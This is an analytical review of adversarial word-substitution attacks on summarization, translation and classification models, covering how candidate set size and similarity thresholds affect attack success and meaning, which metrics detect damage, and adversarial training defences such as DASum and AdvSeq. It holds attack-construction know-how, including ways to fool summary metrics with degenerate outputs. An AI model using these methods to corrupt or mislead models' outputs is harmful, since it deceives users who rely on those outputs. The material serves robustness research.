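They conclude that the altered sentences kept their meaning. Perplexity rose by only 12% and 23% for the first goal, but it more than tripled with two forced keywords, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Even low perplexity would not establish that the meaning was the same, since replacing "asia" with "europe" would leave the sentence just as fluent.

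Michel and colleagues suggest adapting their criterion for keyword attacks. The output score would depend on whether the keyword appears, and the source score on whether it is absent from the input. To catch cases like the summary in which Seq2Sick forced the words "police arrest", the source check would also have to look for synonyms, because the altered input already contained "detectives" and "apprehended".

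### What similarity thresholds let through

Attacks on classifiers often reject a substitution if it lowers the similarity too much. Chiang and Lee list the thresholds for several of them, some of which apply to the word and some to the surrounding text:

| Attack | Minimum word similarity | Minimum text similarity | Texts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | None | 0.7 | 15-word window, with the original |
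| BERT-Attack | None | 0.7 or less, depending on the dataset | Whole text, with the original |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 15-word window, with the original |
| BAE | None | 0.936 | 15-word window, with the previous version |

BAE compares each text with the version before the latest substitution, so small losses in similarity can add up even though its threshold looks the strictest. If two successive changes each had a similarity of 0.936 and moved the vector in the same direction, the similarity to the original would be 0.75.

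#### Word similarity

Chiang and Lee also tested how well word similarity, computed from counter-fitted vectors, can separate synonyms of the right sense from other substitutes. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, and say that a perfect detector scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

| Substitutes to be told apart from right-sense synonyms | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
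| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

A threshold can therefore filter out antonyms and random words, but is much less useful against synonyms of the wrong sense. The last score is below 0.5 because other forms of a word, such as "market" and "marketed", tend to be more similar to it than its synonyms are. Raising the threshold removes good synonyms and keeps these forms, most of which are ungrammatical in the original word's place.

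#### Grammar checkers

An attack could use a grammar checker to remove the grammatical errors it introduces. Chiang and Lee tested one such checker, LanguageTool, on 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors. They made the texts ungrammatical by changing an average of 4.37 verbs in each. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per text, about 22% of the number introduced. For instance, it missed the error in "IBM to hires even more new workers".

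For a summarizer, a wrong verb form is less serious than a wrong fact because a reader can usually still tell what happened. But it makes an attack easier to notice and changes what the attack tests. A model that fails on "to hires" has trouble with bad grammar, which is a different weakness from trouble with synonyms.

### How far success falls under stricter thresholds

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used human judgments to set the thresholds in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Judges read texts that TextFooler had altered and rated whether the meaning was preserved. Their average answer was "Not sure". Morris and colleagues also found that 38% of the alterations made by two leading synonym attacks introduced grammatical errors.

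They then built a stricter version of TextFooler, with a minimum similarity of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for the surrounding text, and used LanguageTool to reject new grammatical errors. The judges' average answer rose to "Agree". When asked which texts a computer had altered, people were right only 58.8% of the time, over 10% lower than for the original TextFooler.

The attack's success rate, however, fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of three review datasets. Some of the lost attacks may have been valid, so changed meanings may not account for the whole drop. Chiang and Lee's word similarity scores suggest that a threshold of 0.9 also removes many real synonyms, and an attack with fewer substitutes will fail more often even if all of them are good.

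The judges approved of the stricter attack, but it preserved meaning partly by switching from synonyms to changes like "vote" to "voted", which LanguageTool often missed. When Chiang and Lee examined its swaps in attacks on a BERT news classifier, 43.2% were other forms of the original word and only 4.3% were synonyms of the right sense.

A summarizer attack could lose more or less than 71 points under the same rules. It could lose less because SummAttacker changes only one word in a Gigaword text, so substitutions have less chance to add up than in TextFooler's attacks, which changed 23% of the words in the news items that Chiang and Lee examined. It could lose more because changing one fact in a document may change its correct summary, whereas a review can keep its rating after such a change. Chen and colleagues did not rerun SummAttacker with a similarity threshold, so their results don't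 show whether the loss would be larger or smaller.

For long articles, the threshold would have to apply to a window around each change. In the toy encoder, a whole-document threshold of 0.98 would allow an attack to replace any 14 words in a 700-word article with unrelated ones. In a 15-word window, replacing a single word with an unrelated one would lower the similarity to 0.933, which is below the threshold.

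### When a summarizer copies the new word

Even if the substitute is a perfect synonym, using it may lower the summarizer's ROUGE score. If the summary of the altered courtroom text had ended in "defense barristers" and the reference said "attorneys", the score would be no higher than with the broken word "barris".

The loss could be common in SummAttacker's results because the attack replaces the word that the decoder attends to most, and the decoder is probably more likely to copy such a word into the summary. If summaries and references had about eight words each, one copied synonym in every third summary would cause a loss as large as SSTIA's on Gigaword.

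Copied synonyms do not necessarily explain the whole loss. The published examples include real errors, and the attack can also replace words that the reference does not contain. ROUGE alone cannot separate the loss caused by errors from the loss caused by faithful copying.

Researchers could estimate the share quite easily because they know which words the attack replaced. Before calculating ROUGE, they could change each substitute in the new summary back to the original word. The ROUGE points recovered would be the penalty for copying. The correction should apply only to substitutes that people accept as synonyms, since otherwise a summary that says "bonfire" would get full credit for "wildfire".

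### Metrics that can separate copying from damage

ROUGE penalizes nearly every changed word. Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, corrupted machine-written summaries of company reports in three ways and counted how often each metric preferred the uncorrupted version:

| Metric | Words replaced by BERT | Words deleted | Adjacent words swapped |
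|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 98.2% | 82.6% | 0% |
| ROUGE-2 | 99.0% | 95.8% | 100% |
| BERTScore | 66.8% | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| BARTScore | 65.6% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| BLEURT | 57.4% | 55.6% | 63.2% |

The last three metrics use language models to compare texts. Their lower figures for replaced words could partly reflect tolerance of synonyms, but the earlier audit of candidate sets found that BERT's replacements are often not synonyms. In 39% of cases where words had been deleted, BERTScore also did not score the complete summary higher. Its lower figure for replaced words must therefore partly reflect insensitivity to real damage.

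Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, report that a summary consisting of a single full stop has an average BERTScore of about 89.2 against natural sentences with default settings. If Chen and colleagues used the same settings, the full stop would score higher than all five summarizers they attacked on Gigaword, none of which scored above 88.90.

METEOR would count a copied synonym as a match if the word is in its database, but it doesn't reliably detect broken text. For one news article, Mu and Lim assembled a summary from sentence fragments such as "three in the. the Ashes and he s." This summary had a METEOR score of 47.26, while a good summary of the same article scored 40.03.

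COMET, a metric trained on human ratings of translations, is another option. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), which covers Indian languages, synonyms and paraphrases had minimal impact on its scores. In the same tests, it was less dependable when changes altered the meaning or structure of a text. It therefore handles synonyms well but may miss some of the errors an attack is meant to cause.

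Length can also distort the comparison. SSTIA's summary of the wildfire text grew from nine words to 13 after the attack. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) found that rewriting a summary at greater length without changing its content lowered its scores on BERTScore and all the word-overlap metrics. Only a few metrics did not depend on length, including SummaQA, which is based on question answering, and some ratings by large language models. However, SummaQA failed another of the five tests outright, and the metrics usually recommended as more content-aware than ROUGE were the worst at detecting irrelevant sentences.

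#### Checking the summary against the document

All the metrics in the table compare the summary with a reference summary written for the original document. A factual-consistency metric compares the summary with a document instead. If researchers give it the altered document, it should mark "bonfire" as consistent and "california" as inconsistent.

Such a metric must also be stable under rewording. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) applies seven kinds of changes to summaries from three datasets, including paraphrases and versions with a less varied vocabulary. The instructions for these rewrites were to keep the meaning the same, so a good metric should give similar scores before and after. MiniCheck, a model that judges whether a document supports a claim, and UniEval, which answers yes-or-no questions about a text's quality, were the most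 stable overall.

An attack study needs a metric that detects errors as well as being stable, since a metric that gave every summary the same score would be perfectly stable. Before relying on MiniCheck or UniEval, researchers should test whether these metrics also detect single wrong words like "gop". They could use a few hundred attacked summaries that people have labelled as correct or incorrect.

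A consistency metric would still miss an attack that makes the summary leave out the main point. "Nato may not attack kosovo" is largely supported by the altered text about Milosevic's army, but it omits the withdrawal that the original summary reported. To detect omissions, researchers could ask people to list the main facts of each original document and count how many appear in the summaries produced before and after the attack, accepting synonyms as matches.

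## What does a larger candidate set add, and what does it cost?

A larger candidate set gives an attack more substitutes to choose from, so its choice usually does more damage. The gain shrinks as the set grows, and the added words are less likely to mean the same as the original word. For summarizers, the evidence comes from one experiment, which measured the damage but not the change in meaning. Studies of translation models and text classifiers have measured both.

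### SummAttacker's results for different values of K

Chen and colleagues attacked BART, SSTIA and DASum on Gigaword with values of K from about 2 to 14. All three models scored lower as K grew. The chart has no value labels, but the main results use K = 10, where DASum scored 35.31 in ROUGE-L and BART scored 32.52.

K had little effect on DASum. The top of the chart's vertical axis is below 36, so DASum can have lost at most about 0.7 points as K rose to 10. The bottom of the axis is above 31.5, so BART can have lost at most about one more point between K = 10 and K = 14.

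At the lowest values of K, the attack may have had few or no usable substitutes. SummAttacker leaves the original word in place when it collects BART's predictions, so the most probable prediction is often the original word. If that counts as one of the K candidates, K = 2 leaves a single substitute, which the filters for stop words and antonyms may then remove. Part of the early decline in ROUGE as K increases could therefore come from the attack gaining a usable substitute for words that previously had none.

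Chen and colleagues chose K = 10 because time and memory use grow with K. For a word of one token, the increase should be slight. BART's prediction already ranks the whole vocabulary, and a single gradient serves every candidate, so each additional candidate requires only a cosine calculation. Words of several tokens require more computation, because the number of combinations to rank can grow much faster than K.

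A better reason for a small K would be to preserve the document's meaning, but the experiment gives no source similarity for each K. The 0.96 similarity for Gigaword applies only to the main setting. If the substitutes at K = 14 changed the meaning more often than those at K = 4, the summaries should have changed too, and some of the fall in ROUGE would not be a model error.

Measuring the effect of candidate set size would take little extra work. BART's ranked list of 50 predictions contains all the shorter lists, so one gradient per document is enough to find the attack's choice at K = 5, 10, 20 and 50. For each document, the researchers would then need to generate four summaries and ask people to compare the four altered versions with the original.

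### Why the gains shrink

Suppose each candidate's score is a random draw from the same normal distribution. The best of K draws then lies this far above the mean, on average:

| Candidates (K) | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain per added candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.005 |
| 40,000 | about 4.2 | 0.00004 |

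Going from 10 candidates to 50 adds 0.71 standard deviations, but going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.26. SummAttacker's own score must level off in any case, because it is a cosine, which cannot exceed 1.

Real candidates also differ in quality. A language model ranks candidates by how well they fit the sentence, so a larger K adds words that fit less well. Suppose a word has three acceptable substitutes, all in the top 10, and the attack's score doesn't depend on how well a candidate fits. The attack would then pick an acceptable substitute 30% of the time at K = 10, 6% at K = 50 and 3% at K = 100.

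The assumption that the score ignores fit is fairly realistic. In Chiang and Lee's audit, synonyms of the right sense made up about the same share of TextFooler's picks as of its candidate sets. If unrelated words tend to do more damage than synonyms, the share of acceptable picks would fall even faster than in this example.

An attack can choose from more substitutions by considering the first ten candidates for every word, rather than going further down the list for a single word. In the same illustration, the best of the 700 substitutions in a 70-word text lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100 candidates for a single word. The real advantage would be smaller, since most words have little influence on the summary.

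### A higher score does not guarantee a worse summary

If the ten candidates at K = 10 are all among the fifty at K = 50, the best score can only stay the same or rise:

$$\max_{w\in C_{50}} \text{score}(w)\;\ge\;\max_{w\in C_{10}} \text{score}(w)\qquad\text{if } C_{10}\subset C_{50}$$

This holds whatever the score measures, so it implies nothing about the summary. In the earlier toy case, SummAttacker would use the more damaging candidate if it were the only one. If the set also contains the candidate with the tiny shift, SummAttacker picks that one because its cosine is higher, so the larger set raises the score but weakens the attack.

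An attack that runs the summarizer on every candidate would avoid this problem because it measures the actual probability of the reference summary. If the attack makes only one change, a larger set could then never raise that probability. ROUGE could still improve, because the summarizer can write a good summary even when the reference is improbable. With several changes, a larger set may also lead a greedy attack to make a more damaging first change that leaves it with worse options for the second.

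When a word has several tokens, a larger candidate set may not include every candidate from a smaller one. SummAttacker keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity, but a larger K also enlarges the pool they come from, so enough new combinations could rank above an old one to push it out. All three models in SummAttacker's test did worse as K grew, an experimental result that the mathematics alone does not guarantee.

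### Ten neighbours or the whole vocabulary

In translation, Michel and colleagues compared two very different candidate sets, the ten nearest neighbours of each word and the whole vocabulary of about 40,000 words. They also tested a third attack that misspells words by swapping two adjacent letters. Each attack could make three substitutions per sentence. The results for word-based models that translate French into English were as follows, on a scale from 0 to 100:

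| Model and attack | Output damage | Source similarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, whole vocabulary | 25.59 | 74.29 | 99.88 |
| LSTM, ten neighbours | 15.22 | 77.62 | 92.84 |
| LSTM, swapped letters | 23.60 | 86.62 | 110.22 |
| Transformer, whole vocabulary | 24.68 | 73.23 | 97.91 |
| Transformer, ten neighbours | 18.59 | 77.88 | 96.47 |
| Transformer, swapped letters | 21.75 | 87.02 | 108.77 |

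On this scale, an attack succeeds on average if the sum exceeds 100. For the LSTM, restricting the candidates to ten neighbours raised source similarity by 3.33 points but lowered output damage by 10.37 points, or 41%. For the transformer, damage fell less (6.09 points, or 25%) and similarity rose more (4.65 points). The restriction lowered the combined score for both models.

Michel and colleagues tested both architectures on Czech, German and French, with whole words and with word pieces. The restriction improved the sum in only two of these 12 comparisons, for the word-based transformer on Czech and German.

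These figures probably understate how well the restriction preserves meaning, because chrF gives little credit for a synonym. Still, the printed examples include poor substitutes. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the attack using the whole vocabulary replaced the first word with "construisant" ("building"), and the attack using ten neighbours replaced it with "interrogez" ("interrogate"). In another sentence, the neighbour that replaced "aussi" ("also") was "plsu", a misspelling of "plus" ("more").

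The comparison also mixes the effects of candidate number and closeness, because the ten neighbours are both fewer than the words in the full vocabulary and closer to the original word. A third version with ten random words per position would separate the two effects.

Results from the letter-swapping attack suggest that the kind of candidate can matter more than the number. The attack's published code makes one misspelling at a time, so each word appears to have had only one candidate. Yet against the word-based LSTM, this attack did 92% as much damage as the one with 40,000 candidates. A word-based model has no entry for a misspelled word and treats it as unknown. Against an LSTM that reads word pieces, as BART does, the letter-swapping attack did 73% as much damage.

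The misspellings score high on source similarity partly because chrF compares characters, and a word with two swapped letters keeps most of its spelling. When Michel and colleagues used METEOR instead, the neighbours scored higher than the misspellings on Czech and German, but not on French.

### Evidence from text classifiers

#### Where the curve flattens

Li and colleagues varied K for five attacks on a BERT classifier, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, while keeping the other limits fixed. On news items, the classifier's accuracy fell as K rose, but it fell very little from K = 50 onward, so they set the limit at 50.

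Beyond that limit, more candidates no longer help the attack, but the substitutes may stop being synonyms long before it is reached. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a larger K lowers the quality of the altered texts. The risk of substitutes that aren't synonyms was especially high in their tests because most of the attacks took candidates from GloVe word vectors, which had not been counter-fitted.

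The flattening may have a second cause besides the shrinking gains in the normal illustration. If a similarity threshold rejects most candidates beyond the fiftieth, raising K past 50 adds few words the attack can use. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to report how many candidates pass the filters at each K.

SSCAE, the attack introduced in *A Semantic, Syntactic, And Context-Aware Natural Language Adversarial Example Generator* (Rafiei Asl et al., 2024), collects K predictions from BERT four times, once for each of four neighbouring words. It merges the lists and filters them by meaning, fluency and part of speech. The paper tested K = 10, 20, 35, 50 and 60 on six datasets. Attack success rose with K, but from K = 50 it rose more slowly while the loss of meaning accelerated.

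They call the improvement at K = 60 and above insignificant and the loss of meaning considerable, but they recommend K = 60 as close to the best value. Their chart shows only the success rate, so readers cannot check how much meaning the attack lost to reach it.

#### More candidates from different sources

Zang and colleagues compared sources of substitutes instead of values of K. With the same greedy search against a BERT classifier, the attacks had these average numbers of candidates per word and success rates:

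| Source of substitutes | Film reviews (IMDB) | Film review sentences (SST-2) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours, filtered | 3.4 candidates, 62.5% | 3.3 candidates, 56.2% | 3.4 candidates, 42.4% |
| WordNet | 3.6 candidates, 73.0% | 3.1 candidates, 64.6% | 3.1 candidates, 52.7% |
| HowNet sememes | 13.9 candidates, 80.5% | 11.0 candidates, 74.8% | 12.9 candidates, 66.3% |

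The first two sources offer about the same number of candidates, but WordNet's success rates are 8 to 11 points higher, so the number of candidates alone does not explain the results. HowNet's larger sets add another 7.5 points on the film reviews, 10.2 on the sentences and 13.6 on the sentence pairs.

HowNet's advantage is largest on the shortest texts, which makes sense given the budget. Zang and colleagues rejected any altered text with more than 25% of its words changed. A ten-word sentence, the shortest they attacked, allows only two changes, so the attack needs a damaging substitute in one of a few positions. A 100-word review allows 25 changes, so the attack depends less on finding a good substitute for any particular word.

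#### More successes, but fewer valid ones

Zang and colleagues also loosened the limits on embedding distance and language-model score in the attack of Alzantot and colleagues, which let in more candidates from the same source. They then asked people to label the sentiment of the altered sentences. An attack counted as valid if the label was still that of the original text. Multiplying the success rate by the share of successes that were valid gives the share of all attacks that were both:

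| Classifier and limits | Successful | Valid among successes | Successful and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, recommended limits | 67.7% | 65.5% | 44.3% |
| LSTM, looser limits | 90.3% | 59.5% | 53.7% |
| BERT, recommended limits | 66.2% | 74.5% | 49.3% |
| BERT, looser limits | 83.5% | 56.5% | 47.2% |

Against BERT, the looser limits raised the success rate by 17.3 points, but the share of attacks that were both successful and valid fell by about two points. That drop could be chance, since people judged only 200 examples. Against the LSTM, the looser limits produced more valid attacks and more invalid ones.

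A larger candidate set can avoid this drawback if its words are better. With HowNet substitutes and particle swarm optimization, 91.2% of the attacks on BERT succeeded and 72.0% of those were valid, so 65.7% of all attacks were both successful and valid. Part of this gain comes from the stronger search.

Validity here means only that the sentiment stayed the same, so a summarizer attack that loosened its limits in this way could lose more.

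### How K and the budget interact

An attack that stops as soon as it succeeds can make up for poor candidates by changing more words, so better candidates reduce the number of changes it needs. Continuing the illustration with normally distributed scores, suppose that an attack needs ten units of damage, that each change contributes the best score among K candidates, and that the contributions add up. The attack would need 18 changes at K = 2, seven at K = 10, five at K = 50 and four at K = 100. Increasing K from 2 to 10 saves 11 changes, but increasing it from 50 to 100 saves only one.

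SummAttacker always changes a fixed number of words, so the candidate set size K affects how much it damages the summary, not how many words it changes. This complicates comparisons between studies, because a larger K may lower the ROUGE score in one study and reduce the share of words changed in another.

A text with fewer changed words is not necessarily closer to the original. Rafiei Asl and colleagues ran SSCAE with and without its filter for meaning. Removing the filter leaves K the same but lets the attack use more of its candidates:

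| Dataset and version | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, with filter | 1.6% | 4.8% | 0.92 |
| Yelp reviews, without filter | 1.2% | 3.2% | 0.73 |
| SNLI sentence pairs, with filter | 11.5% | 16.6% | 0.76 |
| SNLI sentence pairs, without filter | 7.5% | 10.4% | 0.60 |

Without the filter, the attack on Yelp reviews did slightly more damage while changing a third fewer words. But the similarity lost per 1% of words changed rose about fivefold, from 0.017 to 0.084. On SNLI, it rose from 0.014 to 0.038. Under a budget that counts words, the unfiltered attack would appear subtler, although its texts were much less similar to the originals.

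Extra candidates also help more when an attack tests them in combination. SSCAE keeps the most damaging substitutes for several words and tries them together. On film reviews, its success rate was about 85% when it handled one word at a time, whether it kept one substitute or four, because it had already tested each substitute separately and only the best one mattered. When it combined two words with four substitutes each, the rate rose to 91.6%.

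### Setting the limits together

Fixing only one limit does little to make attacks comparable, because an attack can compensate with the others. It can use a very large K under a strict budget, or change most of the text when K is small. Li and colleagues therefore fixed all four limits. They first chose K while holding the share of changed words constant, then chose the share by the same procedure, and tied the query budget to K.

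Under these limits, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 94.5% to 19.1%, TextBugger to 23.5% and BERT-Attack to 27.2%. The attacks used 317 to 339 queries on average, about 15% of the 2,200 allowed for an average news item. For an item of 44 words with K = 50, that is enough to rank every word by deletion and test all the candidates for five or six words. The query budget rarely stopped these attacks, which were limited mainly by K, the share of words they could change and the similarity threshold.

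Newer tests can allow far fewer queries with the same K. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also uses 50 candidates per word, taken from counter-fitted vectors, but allows only 100 queries to the classifier. The rule of Li and colleagues would allow 6,650 for a 133-word Yelp review.

With a limit of 100 classifier runs, testing every candidate would use them all after two words. PivotAttack can use up to 80 of the runs to find words that keep the classifier's label from changing. It then picks the substitute that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, without running the classifier. With these settings, it succeeded against BERT on 9.7% of Yelp reviews and changed 1.0% of the words.

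The attack can also exceed its basic budget of 10% of the words, up to a set maximum, if it has runs left over. When Liang and colleagues fixed the budget at 10%, the success rate against an LSTM fell from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 47.2% on short film reviews. They did not vary the number of candidates.

The effect of a larger K depends on how the attack chooses among the candidates. SummAttacker picks the one with the highest attack score, so a longer list gives it more chances to pick a damaging word with the wrong meaning. PivotAttack picks the most similar candidate, so a longer list can make the new sentence more similar to the original but never less similar. A summarizer attack could combine the two rules by choosing, from the candidates that lower the probability of the reference by at least a set amount, the one closest in meaning to the original word. A larger K would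 then give it more chances to find a substitute that is both damaging and accurate.

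## Why do small substitutions change summaries, and does training on them help?

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for the damage SummAttacker does: the substitutes are rarer than the original words, they lead the model to add words that often occur alongside them, and their effects grow inside the decoder. There is little evidence for any of these explanations. Training on altered documents seems to protect summarizers against similar alterations, but it can also teach them to ignore a document's content.

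### Rare substitutes

Chen and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the attack made the summary worse. On average, the substitutes were four times rarer than the words they replaced. This could matter because a model has fewer chances to learn how a rare word is used. BART also splits rare words into pieces, which may be how "barrister" became "barris" in the courtroom summary.

However, the summaries got worse in all 50 cases. Substitutes that left the summary intact may have been just as rare, because synonyms of a common word are often rarer than the word itself. Showing that rarity matters would require the same figure for those harmless substitutions. Rarity also doesn't explain every failure, since "party" isn't rare in political news.

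### Words that often occur together

The second explanation better fits the "party" example, in which the summary gained the word "gop". Chen and colleagues found that "party" and "gop" occur together six times as often as "government" and "gop". They report that such links are usually strong when an unexpected word appears in a summary, but they give a figure only for this pair.

The figure also leaves out how common each word is. If N(w) is the number of texts that contain the word w, then

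$$\frac{P(\text{gop}\mid\text{party})}{P(\text{gop}\mid\text{government})}=6\times\frac{N(\text{government})}{N(\text{party})}$$

A text with "party" is 12 times as likely to mention "gop" as a text with "government" if "party" is half as common as "government", but only three times as likely if "party" is twice as common.

The wildfire example doesn't fit this explanation. The summary gained the word "california" after the attack replaced "wildfire" with "bonfire", although California probably appears in the news more often with wildfires than with bonfires.

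Better evidence comes from changing people's names. In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) used a test set of 71,763 articles in which earlier researchers had replaced names with ones typical of other countries, without changing the biographical details. In 5.61% of summaries, BART gave the person a different nationality from the one in the article. The rate was 13.41% for Asian names and 0.84% for American ones. In one example, summaries described the same footballer as Indian under the name "Ram Gupta" and Vietnamese under "Minh Nguyen".

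Names are not synonyms, and SummAttacker leaves them unchanged. But these results show on a large scale that a substitute can bring an associated word into the summary, even when nobody chose the substitute to mislead the model.

### How one wrong word affects the rest

The decoder takes its own earlier output as input, so a substitution can affect a summary token directly or by changing an earlier token.

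*Precisely the Point* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that may involve both. An article reported that an aeroplane had crashed in Yorkshire without injuries. When "aeroplane" was changed to "aeroplanes" and "injuries" to "accident", BART wrote that two aeroplanes had crashed, "with one of them landing safely on its roof". The plural partly explains the second aircraft, but the text printed in the paper does not mention a roof. Once the model had written "Two aeroplanes", it was more likely to continue with a phrase like "one of them", which then had to be followed by some detail about that aeroplane.

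Chen and colleagues looked for this build-up of errors in the decoder's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer. In 20 pairs of original and attacked texts, the average distance between the two sets of states was 1.8 in the first layer and 2.5 in the last.

This measurement doesn't test the explanation, because it compares layers, whereas the errors would build up from one token to the next. The vectors may also be longer in the last layer. If their length grew by 39%, as the distance did, the relative difference would be the same in both layers.

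A better test would give the decoder the correct earlier tokens at every step instead of its own. Any remaining errors would come directly from the altered document, and the additional errors in normal generation would come from earlier mistakes.

In *FRSUM*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on unaltered documents. They gave each model the reference summary up to a name or number and checked whether it ranked a different name or number from the document above the correct one. BART did so in 26.7% of cases on XSum and 29.0% on CNN/DailyMail. Some of the XSum failures are unavoidable because its reference summaries contain many facts that are not in the articles. Still, if a model already makes these errors on unaltered documents, a substitution with a small effect may be enough to cause one.

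### Sensitivity that comes from fine-tuning

The same edit can also damage one model's summaries more than another's because of how the models were trained. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) fine-tuned nine models on data that included falsified summaries, such as ones with the opposite sentiment to the document. They then made small changes to the opening sentences of test documents and measured how much more often the summaries left those sentences out.

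On their scale, models trained on clean data scored 3.0 on average, and those trained on falsified data scored between 8.2 and 10.9. These averages cover 11 kinds of change, only one of which is synonym replacement.

Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that the falsified data made the models rely more on the opening sentences. That cannot be the whole explanation, because changing the middle and end of the documents produced a score of 8.2, almost as high as the 8.5 for changing the opening.

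### DASum: training on attacked documents

To make BART more robust, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it with additional altered examples and called the result DASum. If we write the signs so that training minimizes every term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y\mid\hat{x})-\log P(y\mid x,\hat{y})+\mathcal{L}_c$$

The first term is ordinary training on the original document x and its reference summary y. The second uses a document x̂ that SummAttacker has altered, but keeps y as the target.

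The third term changes the decoder's input. Normally, a decoder in training receives the embedding of each correct token. DASum also uses a blurred version ŷ, in which each embedding is an average over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to the words. At a randomly chosen layer ℓ, it then mixes the hidden states from the two inputs:

$$\tilde{h}^{\ell}=0.7\,h^{\ell}+0.3\,\hat{h}^{\ell}$$

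The purpose is to prepare the decoder for the unusual states that an attack causes.

A temperature setting controls how blurred ŷ is, and it was 1 for Gigaword and 0.1 for CNN/DailyMail. If the model gives "attorneys" a probability of 0.7 and "lawyers" 0.3, these are the weights in the average at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, "attorneys" gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so the blurred token is almost the same as an ordinary one. The third term therefore probably adds much less variety on CNN/DailyMail.

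The last term, 𝓛_c, is a consistency loss. It penalizes the model when its predicted probability distributions for the original input differ from those for the altered versions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

On texts attacked by SummAttacker, the models scored:

| Model | Gigaword: ROUGE-1 | Gigaword: QuestEval | CNN/DailyMail: ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail: QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
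| BART | 35.23 | 22.37 | 36.45 | 19.76 |
| SSTIA | 36.55 | 23.76 | 37.49 | 20.21 |
| DASum | 38.15 | 28.17 | 42.17 | 27.14 |

DASum's ROUGE-1 score was 2.92 points higher than BART's on Gigaword and 5.72 points higher on CNN/DailyMail. Part of this lead could come from writing better summaries in general, so the loss caused by the attack is a better measure of robustness. Even with its training, the attack lowered DASum's ROUGE-2 on Gigaword by 10.7%, from 20.75 to 18.53, though Chen and colleagues report that the other models lost more.

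#### Which parts of the training helped

Chen and colleagues also trained versions of DASum that each left out one of the terms, though only for Gigaword. ROUGE-1 on the attacked texts was 36.71 without the term for attacked documents, 37.36 without the mixed decoder states, and 37.21 without the consistency loss.

The attacked documents therefore helped most, but DASum without the loss term for them still scored 1.48 points above BART, about half the full model's lead. That version may also have learned from attacked documents indirectly, because the consistency loss uses them too.

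No version of the model was trained on random synonyms instead of SummAttacker's substitutions. Any added variety in wording might have helped as much, and random synonyms would have taken less computation to produce.

Two further measurements weakly support the explanations behind the design. The share of uncommon words in the training texts rose by 30%. This confirms only that the texts became more varied, though Chen and colleagues take it as direct confirmation that variety improves robustness. The distance between the last-layer hidden states for original and attacked texts was 1.9 for DASum and 2.5 for BART. But a model trained to make similar predictions for both texts would be expected to have similar states, whether or not those states caused the original errors.

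#### Natural typos

A single typo can damage a summary as much as a synonym substitution can. When "conference" became "confecence" in a text about a meeting of European and Mediterranean ministers, BART's summary no longer mentioned the conference and placed the meeting in Greece, although the text said only that the ministers had gathered "here".

Chen and colleagues' larger test on Gigaword took its misspellings from a lookup table. DASum's scores fell less than those of BART and SSTIA on all four measures, although the results appear only in a graph.

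In one example, a text about deaths in a stampede at a Zambian stadium was badly misspelled. SSTIA's summary changed from blaming overcrowding to saying that fans had been injured. DASum's summary, which also blamed overcrowding, did not change.

DASum had an advantage in this test because its training data included natural errors, added at a rate of 30%. Chen and colleagues do not say whether these came from the same lookup table as the test errors. If they did, the model had been trained on many of the misspellings it was later tested on.

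### A defence tested on a different attack

In *Precisely the Point*, Wu and colleagues used different methods to choose substitutes when training and testing AdvSeq, a BART model. During training, they replaced the 15% of tokens with the largest gradients, using the same cosine rule as SummAttacker to choose among similar words. They also trained the model on small shifts in the word embeddings. For the test attack, they ranked words by the effect of deleting them, tried ten neighbours for each and kept a substitute if it lowered the summary's BLEU score.

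This attack reduced BART's ROUGE-L on XSum by 8.75% and its score on FactCC, a model that checks whether a document supports a summary, by 15.53%. Wu and colleagues checked each new summary against the altered document, so faithfully copying a synonym would not alone lower the FactCC score.

AdvSeq lost the least performance of the models tested, according to a chart without exact values. This is better evidence of general robustness than DASum's results, although AdvSeq's training and the test both used words with similar embeddings. The test may also have been easier for AdvSeq than for BART, because both models receive the same altered document in the printed example. An attack tailored to AdvSeq could have reduced its performance more.

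The training also improved summaries of unaltered XSum articles. AdvSeq scored 46.06 on ROUGE-1, compared with 45.20 for BART. Human raters judged its summaries more faithful than BART's in 27.0% of cases and less faithful in 19.5%, with the rest tied. On CNN/DailyMail, however, the FactCC score fell from 76.09 to 72.43, while QuestEval rose slightly. Each training batch took about four times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

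Most of the benefit seems to depend on the consistency loss, which AdvSeq also uses. Training with embedding shifts alone gave a ROUGE-1 score of 46.13 on unaltered XSum articles. Removing the consistency loss lowered the score to 45.25, almost the same as BART's.

### Which substitutes are worth training on

Training on an altered document assumes that the original summary is still correct for it. Poor substitutes break this assumption. In one of AdvSeq's training texts, the phrase "struck by a girl", describing a boy, became "strike girls", and "County Londonderry" became "The Londond". DASum's training has the same weakness. If it includes the wildfire text altered to say "bonfire", it teaches the model to write about a wildfire when the document describes a bonfire.

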